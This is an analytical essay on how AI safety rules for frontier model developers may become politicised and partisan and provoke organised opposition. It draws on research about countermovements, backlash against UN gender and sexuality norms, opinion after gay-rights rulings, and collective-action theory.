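# The politicisation of AI safety regulation and organised opposition to it

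## What it means for a safety rule to become partisan

AI safety rules are legal or agreed duties meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. Politicisation is the process by which an issue gains public attention, draws in more actors and divides them. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans often worked together on AI policy between 2017 and 2022, in Congress and in state legislatures. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes how opportunities for such cooperation then shrank, as lobbying became better coordinated and AI became linked to issues the parties already disagreed on. Everyday talk of "polarisation" and "backlash" tends to blur the questions of whether safety rules go the same way and what sort of opposition they meet.

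### What the rules require, and of whom

A typical safety rule applies to a company that develops a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of what AI can currently do. The company may have to test the model for dangerous abilities before release, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It may also have to publish a plan for managing those dangers, report serious incidents to a public authority and open its practices to an outside auditor. Lawmakers usually set the threshold by the computing power used to train the model, and sometimes also by the developer's revenue, so the duties apply to a small number of large firms and normally not to, for example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool.

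"AI regulation" is a much wider term that also covers biased hiring software, deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, video or audio), child protection and jobs. Pollsters often use it in this wide sense, so a respondent who wants more AI regulation may be thinking of a faked video of a politician and have no view on whether a model developer should be audited.

Partisan divides also differ from one use of AI to another, so it is risky to apply a finding about one use to the rest. In the research that Jacobson and colleagues review, Democrats appear more supportive of government regulation of AI. Yet they also report being more willing to support predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast crime, although they trust the police less. Local policymakers of both parties backed using AI to plan for natural disasters, while researchers found partisan divides at state level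 over consumer protection. None of these findings is evidence about safety testing.

Laws are an equally uncertain guide to partisanship. A near-unanimous vote to set up a task force on AI is weak evidence of how the same legislators would vote on a duty backed by fines. Jacobson and colleagues left task forces out of their case studies because the political stakes are lower when a law regulates nobody.

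### Attention, actors and division

The three-part definition of politicisation comes from research on European integration by Pieter de Wilde, Michael Zürn and others. They needed it because European treaties, long handled by ministers and officials, had become issues in referendums and election campaigns. Attention, which they call salience, is visible in the volume of news coverage or the number of parliamentary questions. The circle of actors grows when more parties, interest groups and citizens spend time or money on the issue. Division grows when opinions move towards opposite extremes and fewer people remain neutral.

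In the stricter versions of the scheme, an issue counts as politicised only when all three are present. A dispute between two companies and a regulator over the wording of a reporting duty doesn't qualify, because hardly anyone is watching. An accident that everybody condemns gets plenty of attention but, at least at first, causes no division.

Some early theorists of European integration expected support for it to grow as more people paid attention. Later work found no such pattern, and critics of the European Union drove much of the politicisation that occurred. Members of parliament and journalists also took up European questions more readily than ordinary citizens did. Legislators could likewise fight bitterly over a safety rule that most voters have never heard of.

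The same literature distinguishes opposition to a policy from opposition to the body that makes policy. This distinction applies fairly well to AI. A company that wants a longer deadline for reporting incidents can reach a compromise with a legislator, but someone who thinks the state should not supervise AI development at all has much less room to compromise.

A safety rule becomes partisan when the parties disagree with each other about it, whether among their politicians, their voters or both. A rule can be politicised without being partisan if the disagreement is within the parties, for example between members who distrust large technology firms and members who distrust regulators.

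### How a line between the parties forms

The usual measure of partisanship among voters is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the two parties' supporters on the same question. The size of the gap doesn't show whether the parties' majorities disagree. Suppose that 80% of party X's voters and 60% of party Y's support rule A, while 60% of X's voters and 40% of Y's support rule B, and nobody is undecided. The gap is 20 points on both rules, but the party majorities oppose each other only on rule B. A legislator from party Y would have most of her party's voters behind her if she voted for rule A, but would go against most of them by voting for rule B.

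The gap also doesn't show the overall level of support. With parties of equal size, 70% of voters back rule A and 50% back rule B. If support for rule A fell over a year to the figures for rule B, a pollster tracking only the gap would report no change.

Most people have not studied the auditing of AI models and are unlikely to start. They can instead rely on a party cue, a signal from a party's leaders about which side of an issue its supporters should take. A president's speech can be a party cue, as can a vote in which nearly all of a party's members take the same side. When leaders are silent, or leaders of both parties send the same signal, voters have less reason to divide by party on a new question.

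Cues can work through dislike as well as trust. Political scientists call hostility towards the other party and its supporters affective polarisation, as distinct from disagreement about what the law should be. A voter who detests the other party may agree with its incident-reporting rule until she learns which party proposed it. Researchers can separate hostility from disagreement by asking two random halves of a sample the same question and naming the rule's sponsor to only one half. In the invented example, if 60% of Y's voters support rule A without the name and 45% support it when told that party X proposed it, naming the party lowers support by 15 points. Amending the text would probably not win those voters back, though an endorsement from one of their own leaders might.

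Issue ownership, the public's habit of associating an issue with one party, gives some subjects a partisan colour before any leader has spoken. Jacobson and colleagues name criminal justice, environmental regulation, consumer protection and racial politics as areas where each American party may already have a settled position. AI had no clear owner in its early years as a policy issue, and it touched many of these areas at once. The sponsors of a bill could therefore choose where to place it, a practice for which the three researchers coined the term "subsystem shopping". (A policy subsystem is the circle of officials, interest groups and experts who deal with one field, together with their usual ways of seeing its problems.)

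Case studies of state AI laws point to four choices that can provoke or avoid a partisan reaction: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for the bill, and which existing policy field it falls under. For example, sponsors could present a requirement to test whether models can help with weapons as a national security measure or as consumer protection, and each framing would attract different allies and raise different suspicions. Academics tended to keep the support of both parties, whereas civil rights groups or technology executives could alienate one of them. The case studies cover only laws that passed, and only those on particular uses of AI, so their findings are a plausible guide for frontier safety rules but still need testing there.

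A cause can benefit from being on one side of a party line, as the American conflict over abortion shows. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (Staggenborg, 2024) follows that conflict over five decades. After the US Supreme Court legalised abortion across the country in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), opponents tried and failed to pass a constitutional amendment against it. They eventually won because a Republican administration appointed three anti-abortion justices, which led to the 2022 *Dobbs* decision overturning *Roe*. A party can bring a cause votes and appointments that no cross-party coalition would supply, but the cause then also shares in the party's defeats.

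### When opponents organise

Countermobilisation is organised action that forms in response to another group's campaign or success and aims to stop or reverse it. The standard account is a 1996 article by the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) quotes the article's definition, in which a countermovement is a network of people and organisations that cares about many of the same issues as the movement it opposes, makes competing claims on the state, and competes for media and public attention.

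Meyer and Staggenborg set out three conditions that favour such a response, which Vidomus (2011), in *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí*, a Czech review of the field, summarises:

- The original movement shows clear signs of success. It has put its subject on the public agenda, attracted media coverage or influenced legislation.
- Its goals threaten the interests of some group. Narrow goals, such as saving one stretch of forest, provoke less opposition than goals framed in broad terms like family, prosperity or freedom.
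- Political allies or other elites are available to the opposition, with resources to offer. Elites whose own interests are at risk may decide that a countermovement could turn things round.

The Sagebrush Rebellion, a protest by ranchers, miners and others in the American West between 1979 and 1983, fits the pattern well. Conservationists had won the Wilderness Act of 1964 and the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which restricted the use of land that western businesses depended on. In 1981 President Reagan made James Watt, a leader of the rebellion, Secretary of the Interior. The protest was already under way, so having an ally in Washington strengthened it but did not create it. Brulle and Aronczyk trace a connection from the rebellion to the later Wise Use movement, and from there to organised resistance to climate policy. Wise Use grew from an estimated 200 member groups in 1988 to more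 than 1,500 in 1995.

Research on climate policy also suggests why a law may provoke more opposition than a campaign for one. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, a study of groups opposed to climate action around the world from 1990 to 2018, argues that government action makes more potential opponents aware of an issue, imposes costs on some of them and gives them something specific to oppose. By that reasoning, an AI safety bill would face the most serious resistance when it is about to become binding.

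It is less clear how large a success has to be to provoke countermobilisation. Vidomus reports that scholars generally agree a crushing victory does not provoke it, because the losers are paralysed and see no hope of reversing the result. *Roe* fits that view poorly. It was about as complete a legal victory as a movement can win, yet Staggenborg describes how the momentum passed immediately to the losing side, which could draw on the infrastructure of the Catholic Church and fought on in Congress, state legislatures, the courts and the streets. *Dobbs* later mobilised supporters of abortion rights in the same way. Both sides seem to have understood that defeat mobilises supporters. When the Supreme Court upheld *Roe* in 1992 but allowed new restrictions, each side hurried to declare itself the loser. Perhaps a victory paralyses opponents only when it leaves them nowhere else to fight, which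 is rare in American politics.

Money affects how long the opposition lasts. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 26 gun control and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grew during policy fights and after focusing events, which are sudden, visible incidents that draw attention to a risk. Gun rights groups had steadier revenue, so they kept growing for longer and depended far less on moments of high attention. A movement that relies on alarming incidents to recruit supporters may therefore match a better-funded opponent for a few months and then fall behind.

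### Three things people call backlash

Backlash is a strong hostile reaction against a norm or policy, aimed at restoring an earlier state of affairs. Scholars use the word for governments' resistance to international human rights norms, and journalists use it for almost any setback. In disputes over regulation, it commonly refers to one of three events.

One is a shift in mass opinion. Staggenborg reports that after *Dobbs*, polls showed growing support for legal abortion, and voters in traditionally Republican Kansas rejected by a large margin an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. Establishing such a shift requires answers to the same survey question from before and after the event, or the result of a popular vote.

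A campaign led by elites can run without any such shift. In 1989 the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, began issuing reports that stressed uncertainty in climate science, and other think tanks followed. Brulle and Aronczyk cite a count that linked conservative think tanks to 92% of the books sceptical of climate change published between 1972 and 2005. Many people in this network opposed climate policy on principle, whether or not they stood to lose money by it, because they saw it as a licence for government to intervene throughout the economy.

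Lobbying by firms that bear the costs of a rule is narrower than partisan opposition and often quieter. In the 1970s the public relations consultant E. Bruce Harrison brought contractors, corporations and labour unions together in the National Environmental Development Association, which worked for three decades to soften particular federal environmental bills. Firms do not always get their way. Harrison had earlier helped the chemical industry attack *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, but the United States still banned DDT.

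The three can reinforce one another, and participants sometimes disguise one as another. Vidomus notes that industrial lobbies often set up front groups, which can use tactics that a company answerable to its shareholders would avoid. A corporate campaign could therefore be mistaken for a citizens' revolt against a safety rule. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that voters are insincere because there is corporate money on their side.

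### Two American instruments

Meyer and Staggenborg expected lasting conflicts of this kind to be more common in federal systems, where different levels of government can compete. In the United States, for example, a group that loses at the state level can take its case to the federal government. But Vidomus cites research on Israel, a unitary state, where deep divisions over values were enough to produce such conflicts.

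Opponents of state AI regulation may ask Congress for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress can set a ceiling, which prevents states from going further, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force. Supporters of a ceiling usually argue that companies need one national standard, while critics reply that it may remove state protections before Congress has replaced them with anything comparable.

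Opponents and supporters of a rule can also try to change who sits in the legislature. In the US, they can fund a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its advertisements need not mention the issue that motivated its donors, so one funded by AI companies or safety advocates can campaign on immigration or the cost of living.

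## How international norms have provoked organised opposition since the 1990s

International norms are shared standards of how states or firms should behave. No world legislature can repeal them, so their opponents have fewer options than opponents of an American state law, who can turn to Congress, the courts or the next election. Opponents of international norms have instead fought over the wording of treaties and United Nations resolutions, withheld money and recruited friendly governments. The conflict at the UN over women's rights and sexual orientation has run since the early 1990s, long enough to show who organises against a norm, how they do it and what they achieve.

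### The norm life cycle and its missing opponents

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published what became the standard account of how norms spread. Campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. Once enough have done so, others follow quickly in a "norm cascade". Eventually states build the standard into their laws and institutions, and officials follow it without much thought.

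CEDAW, the UN's 1979 treaty on discrimination against women, seems to fit this life cycle well, but the number of ratifications overstates how far states had accepted the norm. *Control, alt, delete* (Sanders and Jenkins, 2022) lists only seven holdouts, among them the United States, Iran and the Holy See (the Vatican). However, many governments that ratified the treaty attached reservations. Some declared that particular provisions did not bind them, and others that they would read the treaty in the light of domestic laws that contradicted it. Later opponents therefore had plenty of existing resistance to build on.

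The norm life cycle model says little about organised opponents, except as governments that have not yet accepted the norm. Most researchers studied how to get states to comply once a norm had passed its tipping point, and Sanders and Jenkins criticise them for neglecting campaigns to reverse it. Clifford Bob's *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics* (2012) was an early exception. It describes rival transnational networks, in which conservative organisations form alliances across borders much as human rights groups do. In this account, a campaign's progress depends on its opponents' skill and resources as well as its own.

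In 2015, Jonathan Symons and Dennis Altman extended the idea from campaigners to states in work on what they called norm polarisation. In a polarised dispute, groups of states commit to opposite standards, and a government's position on the norm becomes a sign of which group it belongs to. If the life cycle account is right, the number of holdouts should fall, whereas in a polarised dispute they should become more committed and may gain recruits.

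The record on sexual orientation looks more like polarisation. The UN Human Rights Council passed its first resolution on the basic rights of gay and transgender people in 2011 and appointed an independent expert on the subject in 2016. Russia banned "gay propaganda" in 2013, and Hungary and Georgia later passed restrictions too. *The New Global Struggle Over Gender, Rights, and Family Values* (Brechenmacher, 2025) records that Uganda, which already outlawed same-sex relations, tightened its law in 2023 with an act that punishes them with life imprisonment. Timing alone can't prove that the UN decisions caused these national laws, and each government also had domestic reasons for acting.

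### Thirty years of argument over words

Governments clashed over the language of women's rights at the UN conferences on population in Cairo (1994) and on women in Beijing (1995). The Holy See and several Catholic, Islamic and post-Soviet states resisted explicit recognition of abortion rights and challenged the idea that "gender" meant anything other than biological sex. The 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, defined gender as "the two sexes, male and female, within the context of society" in response to a similar dispute. The word was still contentious many years later, when Poland objected to "gender equality" in an EU text on AI.

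Disputes over single words matter because diplomats cite earlier texts when they write new ones, so a phrase in one resolution tends to return in the next and gain authority. Expert committees then interpret it. CEDAW refers to reproductive rights only in general terms, but the 23 experts who oversee the treaty have since stated that denying a woman a safe abortion is a form of gender-based violence and may in some circumstances amount to torture. Critics reply that governments never agreed to this when they ratified the treaty. Sanders and Jenkins defend the broader reading, but they accept that the repeated phrases do threaten its opponents' position.

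Sanders calls the opponents' strategy norm spoiling, which means directly challenging an existing norm to weaken its influence. She and Jenkins describe three ways of doing this through language, one of which is to control what people can say. In 1984, for example, the Reagan administration stopped funding foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortion as a method of family planning, even if they did so with their own money and within local law. Democratic presidents suspended the policy and Republican presidents revived it. In his first term, Donald Trump extended it from family planning funds to the entire $9 billion US global health budget.

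Spoilers can also alter what a right means. In 2019 the US State Department set up a Commission on Unalienable Rights, whose members treated religious freedom as older and more basic than rights that the UN had recognised since 1948. Its defenders thought that loose talk of new rights devalued the old ones. A blunter tactic is to have wording deleted. In the spring of 2019 the United States threatened to veto Security Council Resolution 2467, against sexual violence in war, and let it pass only after other members removed references to survivors' sexual and reproductive healthcare.

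By then the opposition had become a broad coalition. *The personal is global political* (Cupać and Ebetürk, 2020) lists post-Soviet, Catholic and Islamic states, the United States, the Vatican and conservative non-governmental organisations (NGOs), with occasional support from bodies such as the League of Arab States. Belarus, Egypt and Qatar led a separate group of 25 countries called the Group of Friends of the Family. These governments disagree about a great deal, including religion, but they could work together because a coalition trying to remove text doesn't have to agree on what should replace it, whereas supporters of a new norm have to agree on every line.

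The NGOs supplied much of the expertise. Allan Carlson, a former Reagan administration official, founded the World Congress of Families in 1997, and its annual meetings brought together Catholic, Orthodox, Mormon and evangelical campaigners with sympathetic politicians. Cupać and Ebetürk argue in *Competitive mimicry* that conservative NGOs became effective at the UN partly because they learned its working practices. Many of them hold consultative status, which lets them run side events and meet diplomats. In 2017 two of them, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for Family and Human Rights (C-Fam), joined the official American delegation to the annual meeting of the UN Commission on the Status of Women. The Trump administration told its diplomats at the UN to use talking points that C-Fam had drafted.

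The coalition's clearest results are in official texts. In September 2019 the United States and 19 other governments, including Brazil, Hungary, Russia and Saudi Arabia, announced that they did not support the phrase "sexual and reproductive health and rights" in UN documents. A year later some of them issued the Geneva Consensus Declaration, which denies that there is an international right to abortion. Brechenmacher reports that language on abortion disappeared from the Commission's agreed documents from 2017. *Special Section introduction* (Cupać and Mos, 2025) describes C-Fam's high spirits during the Commission's March 2025 session.

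The picture is more mixed in national law, which a coalition does not control just because it can remove a phrase from a UN text. More countries have decriminalised abortion in recent decades, although restrictions have become more common in the past several years. Türkiye withdrew in 2021 from the Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women. Poland's government began to withdraw in 2020, but its successor reversed course.

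### Telling backlash from ordinary opposition

Most resistance to a rule is routine politics. In *Conceptualising backlash politics*, Alter and Zürn distinguish backlash politics from routine politics by three elements, all of which must be present. The participants want to return to an earlier social condition. Their goals or tactics are extraordinary, meaning that they break with the accepted ways of doing politics. And their cause has entered mainstream public debate. Nostalgia, emotional appeals, the breaking of taboos and attempts to reshape institutions are not part of the definition, but they often accompany backlash politics and make it spread faster and last longer.

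Cupać and Ebetürk applied the test to the coalition at the UN and concluded that it passes. The aim of restoring the "natural family" is a return to the past almost by definition. Whether the tactics are extraordinary is harder to judge, since diplomats routinely argue over wording. A threat to veto a resolution on wartime rape because of one phrase about healthcare more plausibly qualifies. Brechenmacher's account complicates the claim that the movement aims only to return to the past. She finds that it is no longer merely reactive, and that its members promote rival norms about family, religion and national sovereignty and have built their own international forums to develop them.

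Alter and Zürn name three possible outcomes. The reaction may fade, create a lasting new dividing line in politics, or restore something like the old order. These categories help classify cases but don't indicate how likely each outcome is. Their closing article, *Theorising backlash politics* (2020), offers only a "proto-theory" of the causes.

The definition is useful for AI because it excludes so much. A company's request for a longer deadline does not meet it, and even a well-funded campaign against a bill might not if it aimed only to weaken the bill. A movement to abolish the public bodies that supervise AI would come much closer if its supporters openly defied those bodies and it was regularly in the news.

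### When the critic is a foreigner

Governments and campaigners often enforce a norm by shaming, or publicly naming, states that violate it. The political scientists Jack Snyder and Rochelle Terman have both studied why shaming can strengthen the leader it targets. Suppose a country's citizens half-suspect that their police mistreat prisoners. If a foreign government condemns the police, the leader can change the subject from prisons to the nation's honour, and may win credit for answering back from people who had no opinion about prisons. The leader can dismiss criticism from a rival power more easily than criticism from an ally, because the audience already doubts the rival's motives.

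Survey experiments can test the part of this argument that concerns public opinion. Researchers show a report of foreign criticism to a randomly chosen part of the sample, then ask everyone about their own country's record. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones's experiments in China suggest that criticism from the United States can lead Chinese citizens to defend their country's human rights record, because they see the criticism as an attack by a hostile power. These experiments record only what citizens think within minutes of reading the report, so they would miss a policy change that privately embarrassed officials might make a year later.

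Public opinion is only one resource in fights over international norms. Hopgood, Snyder and Vinjamuri, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the future of human rights, trace backlash to people who are threatened by human rights and powerful enough to resist them. Some openly challenge the norm and rouse the public against it. Others ignore it or borrow its language, for example by restricting free speech to protect the "rights of the community". Democratic governments do these things too. The three scholars add that backlash can also work in favour of rights, citing the protests that followed Trump's first election.

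Almost anyone can allege foreign interference, including foreigners. In 2019 the UN's population agency and the governments of Kenya and Denmark held a summit in Nairobi on family planning and maternal deaths. An expert at the Washington-based Heritage Foundation criticised it as "cultural colonialism", and the American ambassador attacked it in an article for Kenyan readers.

Foreign criticism doesn't always backfire. In 2024, Gambian lawmakers advanced a bill to lift the country's ban on female genital mutilation, citing the recommendations of Islamic leaders, but withdrew it after strong protests at home and abroad. The domestic protests may have mattered most, since they made it difficult to present the ban as something only foreigners wanted.

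### What happened to American opinion on gay rights

In the months before the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in June 2015 that same-sex couples have a right to marry, commentators on both sides warned the judges against going too far too fast. They feared that a sweeping decision would turn the public against gay people for years. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of the court's liberal justices, had publicly expressed the same worry.

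Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) tested that fear in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*. To make the claim one that evidence could disprove, they defined backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion against a policy or group, in response to an event that threatens the status quo. They ran online experiments on marriage equality, with respondents randomly assigned to groups. They also used data from large surveys and natural experiments, in which a real event takes the place of random assignment by the researcher.

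*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) found no backlash, even among evangelical Christians. UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash* reports no significant difference in attitudes among the general public, among members of groups that openly disagreed with the court's rulings, or among people whose psychological traits should have made them especially prone to backlash.

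A result of "no significant difference" means that any change was too small to distinguish from chance, not that there was none. Anger that lasted only two weeks would not count as backlash under the researchers' definition. Many evangelicals may also have opposed same-sex marriage so firmly already that they had little room to become more hostile. Opinion does sometimes shift after a court ruling, as it did in favour of legal abortion after *Dobbs*. Still, the prediction was of a lasting surge in anti-gay feeling among ordinary voters, and the researchers looked for it where it should have been easiest to find.

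This left a puzzle, because the fierce reaction to gay rights that journalists and scholars had described was real. *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) tries to reconcile the two. In its theory, leaders who already oppose gay rights respond to a court ruling by raising money, organising and campaigning. Most of the people they mobilise already shared their view. The number of opponents hardly changes, but more of them are active, so a reporter at a crowded rally may conclude that the public has turned against gay rights.

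Backlash led by elites can still change the law. Brechenmacher counts 49 new state laws against gay and transgender people in the United States in 2024, nine years after *Obergefell*, many of them aimed specifically at transgender people. Charles Anthony Smith, who worked on the 2016 study, concluded from it that minorities should demand their rights "without hesitation", since moving fast does not turn the public against them. This advice goes further than the study's evidence, which addresses the danger from voters but not the danger from organised opponents, who can win in a legislature without any change in public opinion.

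Likewise, steady polls would be poor evidence that an AI safety rule was safe from organised opposition. An observer would also need records of donations, lobbying, lawsuits and new groups.

### Five conditions that favour backlash

The research supports five hypotheses about the conditions under which a norm is more likely to provoke organised opposition. All five are weakened because scholars mostly study places where backlash occurred, and so learn less about places where the same conditions were present but no backlash followed. Like Meyer and Staggenborg's account of countermovements, the hypotheses also assume that a norm has had some success for opponents to react against. Brechenmacher sees less escalation in the Middle East and the Gulf, where governments never adopted many of the standards now contested elsewhere.

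- The norm touches a group's identity or status. Most of the recent reversals in women's rights concern sexuality, gender roles and reproduction. Far fewer concern women's economic rights or their participation in politics, although these also cost somebody something. American evangelicals are the awkward case: same-sex marriage plainly touched their identity, and yet Bishin and colleagues found no shift in their opinions. Identity may therefore matter more as material for leaders than as a trigger for followers. In AI politics, a complaint about the price of an audit would not meet this condition. It would be present if opponents described a safety rule as an insult to their nation, faith or profession, and if membership of that group predicted opposition better than financial exposure did. Disputes over climate and vaccination show that a rule about a physical risk can acquire this kind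 of meaning.

- People see the norm's sponsor as a rival or an outsider. This is the central claim of the shaming research, and it fits the way in which nationalist governments present gender equality as a product of Western liberalism. A home-grown sponsor is no guarantee of peace, however. In South Asia, recent waves of local feminist activism provoked stronger resistance from religious and ethno-nationalist movements. For an AI rule, the best test is a survey experiment that varies the named sponsor: a foreign government, a national legislator, a company, a charity with wealthy donors. If support falls sharply for one of these names, the condition holds for that audience.

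- The norm arrives through pressure and has few local advocates. Hopgood and colleagues attribute many failures of human rights campaigns to weak roots in local coalitions, and Gambia's ban on genital mutilation survived when people inside the country defended it. The American restrictions on abortion funding point the other way. They were about as coercive as a norm can be, and many of the health organisations that depended on the money complied or fell silent. The organised response came from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, whose ministers led an initiative to replace the lost funds. Pressure seems to produce open resistance mainly among those who can afford it. An AI case would qualify if a state accepted testing or audit duties as the price of market access, aid or advanced chips, and no domestic legislator, professional body or civic group had asked for them beforehand.

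- Leaders can gain by resisting. Trump's defence of traditional gender roles was a central part of his appeal to evangelical supporters, and spoiling norms at the UN was a cheap way to honour it. But the Holy See has led the opposition for decades without an electorate to please, so conviction can be enough. The sign to look for in AI politics is a reward that follows the act of opposing: a rise in donations, an endorsement, a primary victory or better poll ratings after a politician attacks a safety rule. A politician who opposes a rule and gets nothing for it is evidence against the condition, even if she makes a great deal of noise.

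- Opponents already have a network. C-Fam and the Heritage Foundation had staff, contacts and draft language ready when a sympathetic administration took office in 2017, which helps to explain how quickly it acted. In Asia, by contrast, Brechenmacher finds that local conservatism, and in East Asia anxiety about falling birth rates, mattered more than transnational networks did. An opposition can evidently grow without one. For AI, one would list the organisations that fight a particular safety rule and check when each was founded, who funds it and what it worked on before. If most of them are older than the rule and already share donors, lawyers or lobbyists, the condition is met. If most appeared afterwards, the rule itself probably brought them into being.

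## Groups united by identity and groups united by risk

The fights at the United Nations concerned people's sex, sexuality, family and faith. An AI safety rule concerns a harm that could reach almost anyone, so the history of gay rights and women's rights may be a poor guide to the opposition it will meet. Whether it is depends largely on what unites the people on each side. An identity-based constituency is a group of supporters or opponents who share an identity, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a profession. A risk-based constituency is a group united by exposure to a possible harm, or by worry about it, rather than by a shared identity.

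### Membership, loyalty and demands

Members of a church know that they belong to it, and an organiser can reach them through the pastor. People exposed to a risk often don't know that they are exposed. If the risk is an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon, nearly everyone is exposed, and the organiser has no particular person to contact who could reach them.

Members of an identity group also have reasons to stay together that have nothing to do with politics. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) follows the sociologist Max Weber in separating associations that people join for a rational purpose from communal groups such as families, which rest on affection. Olson, an economist, thought his theory of why groups fail to act was not much use for studying communal and religious groups. A congregation can lose a political vote and still meet for worship as usual.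 Members of a risk-based group are held together mainly by concern about the risk, so they have little reason to keep in touch once news coverage fades.

This affects how long each kind of group stays active. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, a 1998 essay on American environmental law, Melnick recalls Marver Bernstein's 1955 argument that most regulatory laws come out of brief moments of intense public agitation. Once attention fades, Bernstein thought, the regulator has to handle conflicts without help from voters or national leaders. It starts to avoid conflict with the firms it supervises and eventually surrenders to them.

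The two kinds of group also face different opponents. A claim to equal status tends to provoke people who feel that their own standing will fall, even if it costs them no money. A rule about a risk usually meets its first resistance from whoever has to pay for it. Those opponents can often accept a compromise, because a testing duty can apply above a higher or lower computing threshold, start in six months or two years, and carry a large or small fine. Demands for recognition are harder to split, because a marriage is either legally valid or not. Both patterns have exceptions. Some governments offered same-sex couples civil unions as a halfway step, and a campaigner who wants to halt AI development altogether is not negotiating over a threshold.

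### The arithmetic of who organises

Olson argued that, contrary to a common assumption, a group with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it, even when every member is rational and would gain. In a large group, one member's contribution makes almost no difference to the result, and she enjoys the result whether or not she contributes. She does best by leaving the work to others, which economists call free-riding. Because every member is in the same position, the group does nothing unless someone compels members to contribute or offers a separate benefit to those who do.

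A hypothetical rule would cost five firms $20 million each, $100 million in all, and be worth $10 to each of 100 million people, $1 billion in all. The $10 could represent a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding a $10 million loss. In this example, spending $4 million on campaigning for or against the rule shifts its chance of passing by 25 percentage points, and every dollar has the same effect.

The firms can split the cost of a campaign against the rule at $800,000 each, and the campaign saves each of them an expected $5 million. Even a firm that counts only the effect of its own share gains more than it spends, since its $800,000 lowers the rule's chances by five percentage points, which is worth $1 million to it. If every beneficiary gave four cents, they could fund an equally large campaign for the rule and gain $2.50 each on average. But a single citizen would first have to hear that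 the rule existed, and if she then gave $4, she would raise its chances by one forty-thousandth of a percentage point, which is worth $0.0000025 to her.

Olson found that members of small groups often do act, though less than would be best for the group, and that the largest member tends to bear a disproportionate share of the expense. If one firm faced $60 million of the cost and the other four faced $10 million each, the largest firm would gain by paying for the whole campaign, so the others would not need to contribute.

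This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the rule is a good one. If the rule were worth only 50 cents to each person, or $50 million in total, it would cost twice what it was worth, and the firms would have the same reason to fight it. Heavy lobbying by the firms that would pay is therefore not evidence that a rule is good or bad.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by the same contrast. His scheme sorts policy changes by whether their costs and their benefits are each concentrated on a few people or dispersed among many. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) compares it with a rival scheme. Wilson doubted economists' claim that regulated industries capture their regulators, so in the late 1970s he sent students to study how government agencies made their decisions, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*.

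The invented rule has concentrated costs and dispersed benefits. Wilson called this combination "entrepreneurial politics" because an entrepreneur has to mobilise the beneficiaries. *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, gives closing loopholes as an example. In "client politics", a few people gain at the expense of many, as with federal spending on particular rivers and harbours. When both costs and benefits are concentrated, organised groups fight each other, and when both are dispersed, the outcome depends more on what the majority wants.

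By this reasoning, a duty to test AI models should provoke less cultural backlash than a change in the law on marriage or abortion, because it doesn't lower the standing of any religion, sex or ethnic group. But the people it protects are scattered and mostly unaware of it, while the firms that would pay for it are few, rich and already in touch with one another. A safety rule could therefore fail, or survive only in a weakened form, without any public revolt.

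### How large groups organise anyway

Several national environmental organisations have prospered for decades, although Olson's logic, taken literally, makes the existence of groups like the Sierra Club unlikely. Melnick attributes their success partly to unusual sources of funding. Some groups offered members calendars, recreation guides and discounts. Others depended at first on grants from foundations such as Ford and Carnegie, and later relied more on legal fees recovered under environmental statutes.

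He thinks these groups depended in the long run on what Wilson called purposive incentives, the satisfaction of serving a cause. Asked how environmentalists could compete with highly paid industry lobbyists, a Sierra Club employee replied that "they're mercenaries and we're true believers". Such people kept working on the Clean Air Act for years after the public had stopped following it, which is roughly what Bernstein had thought impossible.

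Campaigners also learned to use voters who weren't paying attention. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, labelled votes in Congress as for or against consumers. Journalists reported the labels, and challengers used them against sitting members. After Nader had roused the public several times, the threat of doing it again was usually enough. Environmental groups copied him with a "Dirty Dozen" list of the legislators with the worst records. The method works only if the public broadly agrees with the campaigners. Environmentalists had that support. In 1990 and 1991, about 60% of Americans thought there was too little environmental regulation and only 15% thought there was too much.

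Those who pay for regulation are not always united, either. The economist Bruce Yandle described many regulatory coalitions as alliances of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists support a ban on Sunday drinking for moral reasons, and bootleggers because it closes their legal competitors for a day. In 1977 environmentalists joined with producers and miners of dirty eastern coal to win a requirement that power stations use scrubbers, which clean their smoke. According to the study that Melnick cites, the requirement was worse for both the economy and the environment than obvious alternatives.

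The suspicion that large AI developers welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals is a bootlegger argument. Melnick accepts that alliances between bootleggers and Baptists occur, but he considers the bootleggers junior partners who seldom start a policy and cannot keep it going for long after the Baptists lose influence. A firm that gains from a rule may have had very little to do with its passage.

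Melnick argues that groups that rely on purposive incentives are almost certain to spread an apocalyptic and moralistic message and to demonise their opponents. He calls environmentalism, which most Americans then supported, a "secular religion" with clergy, crusades and heresies. The description is unkind, but it suggests how a risk-based group can solve its membership problem by becoming more like an identity group, and why outsiders might then start to see its subject as other people's concern.

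### Climate change as a party identity

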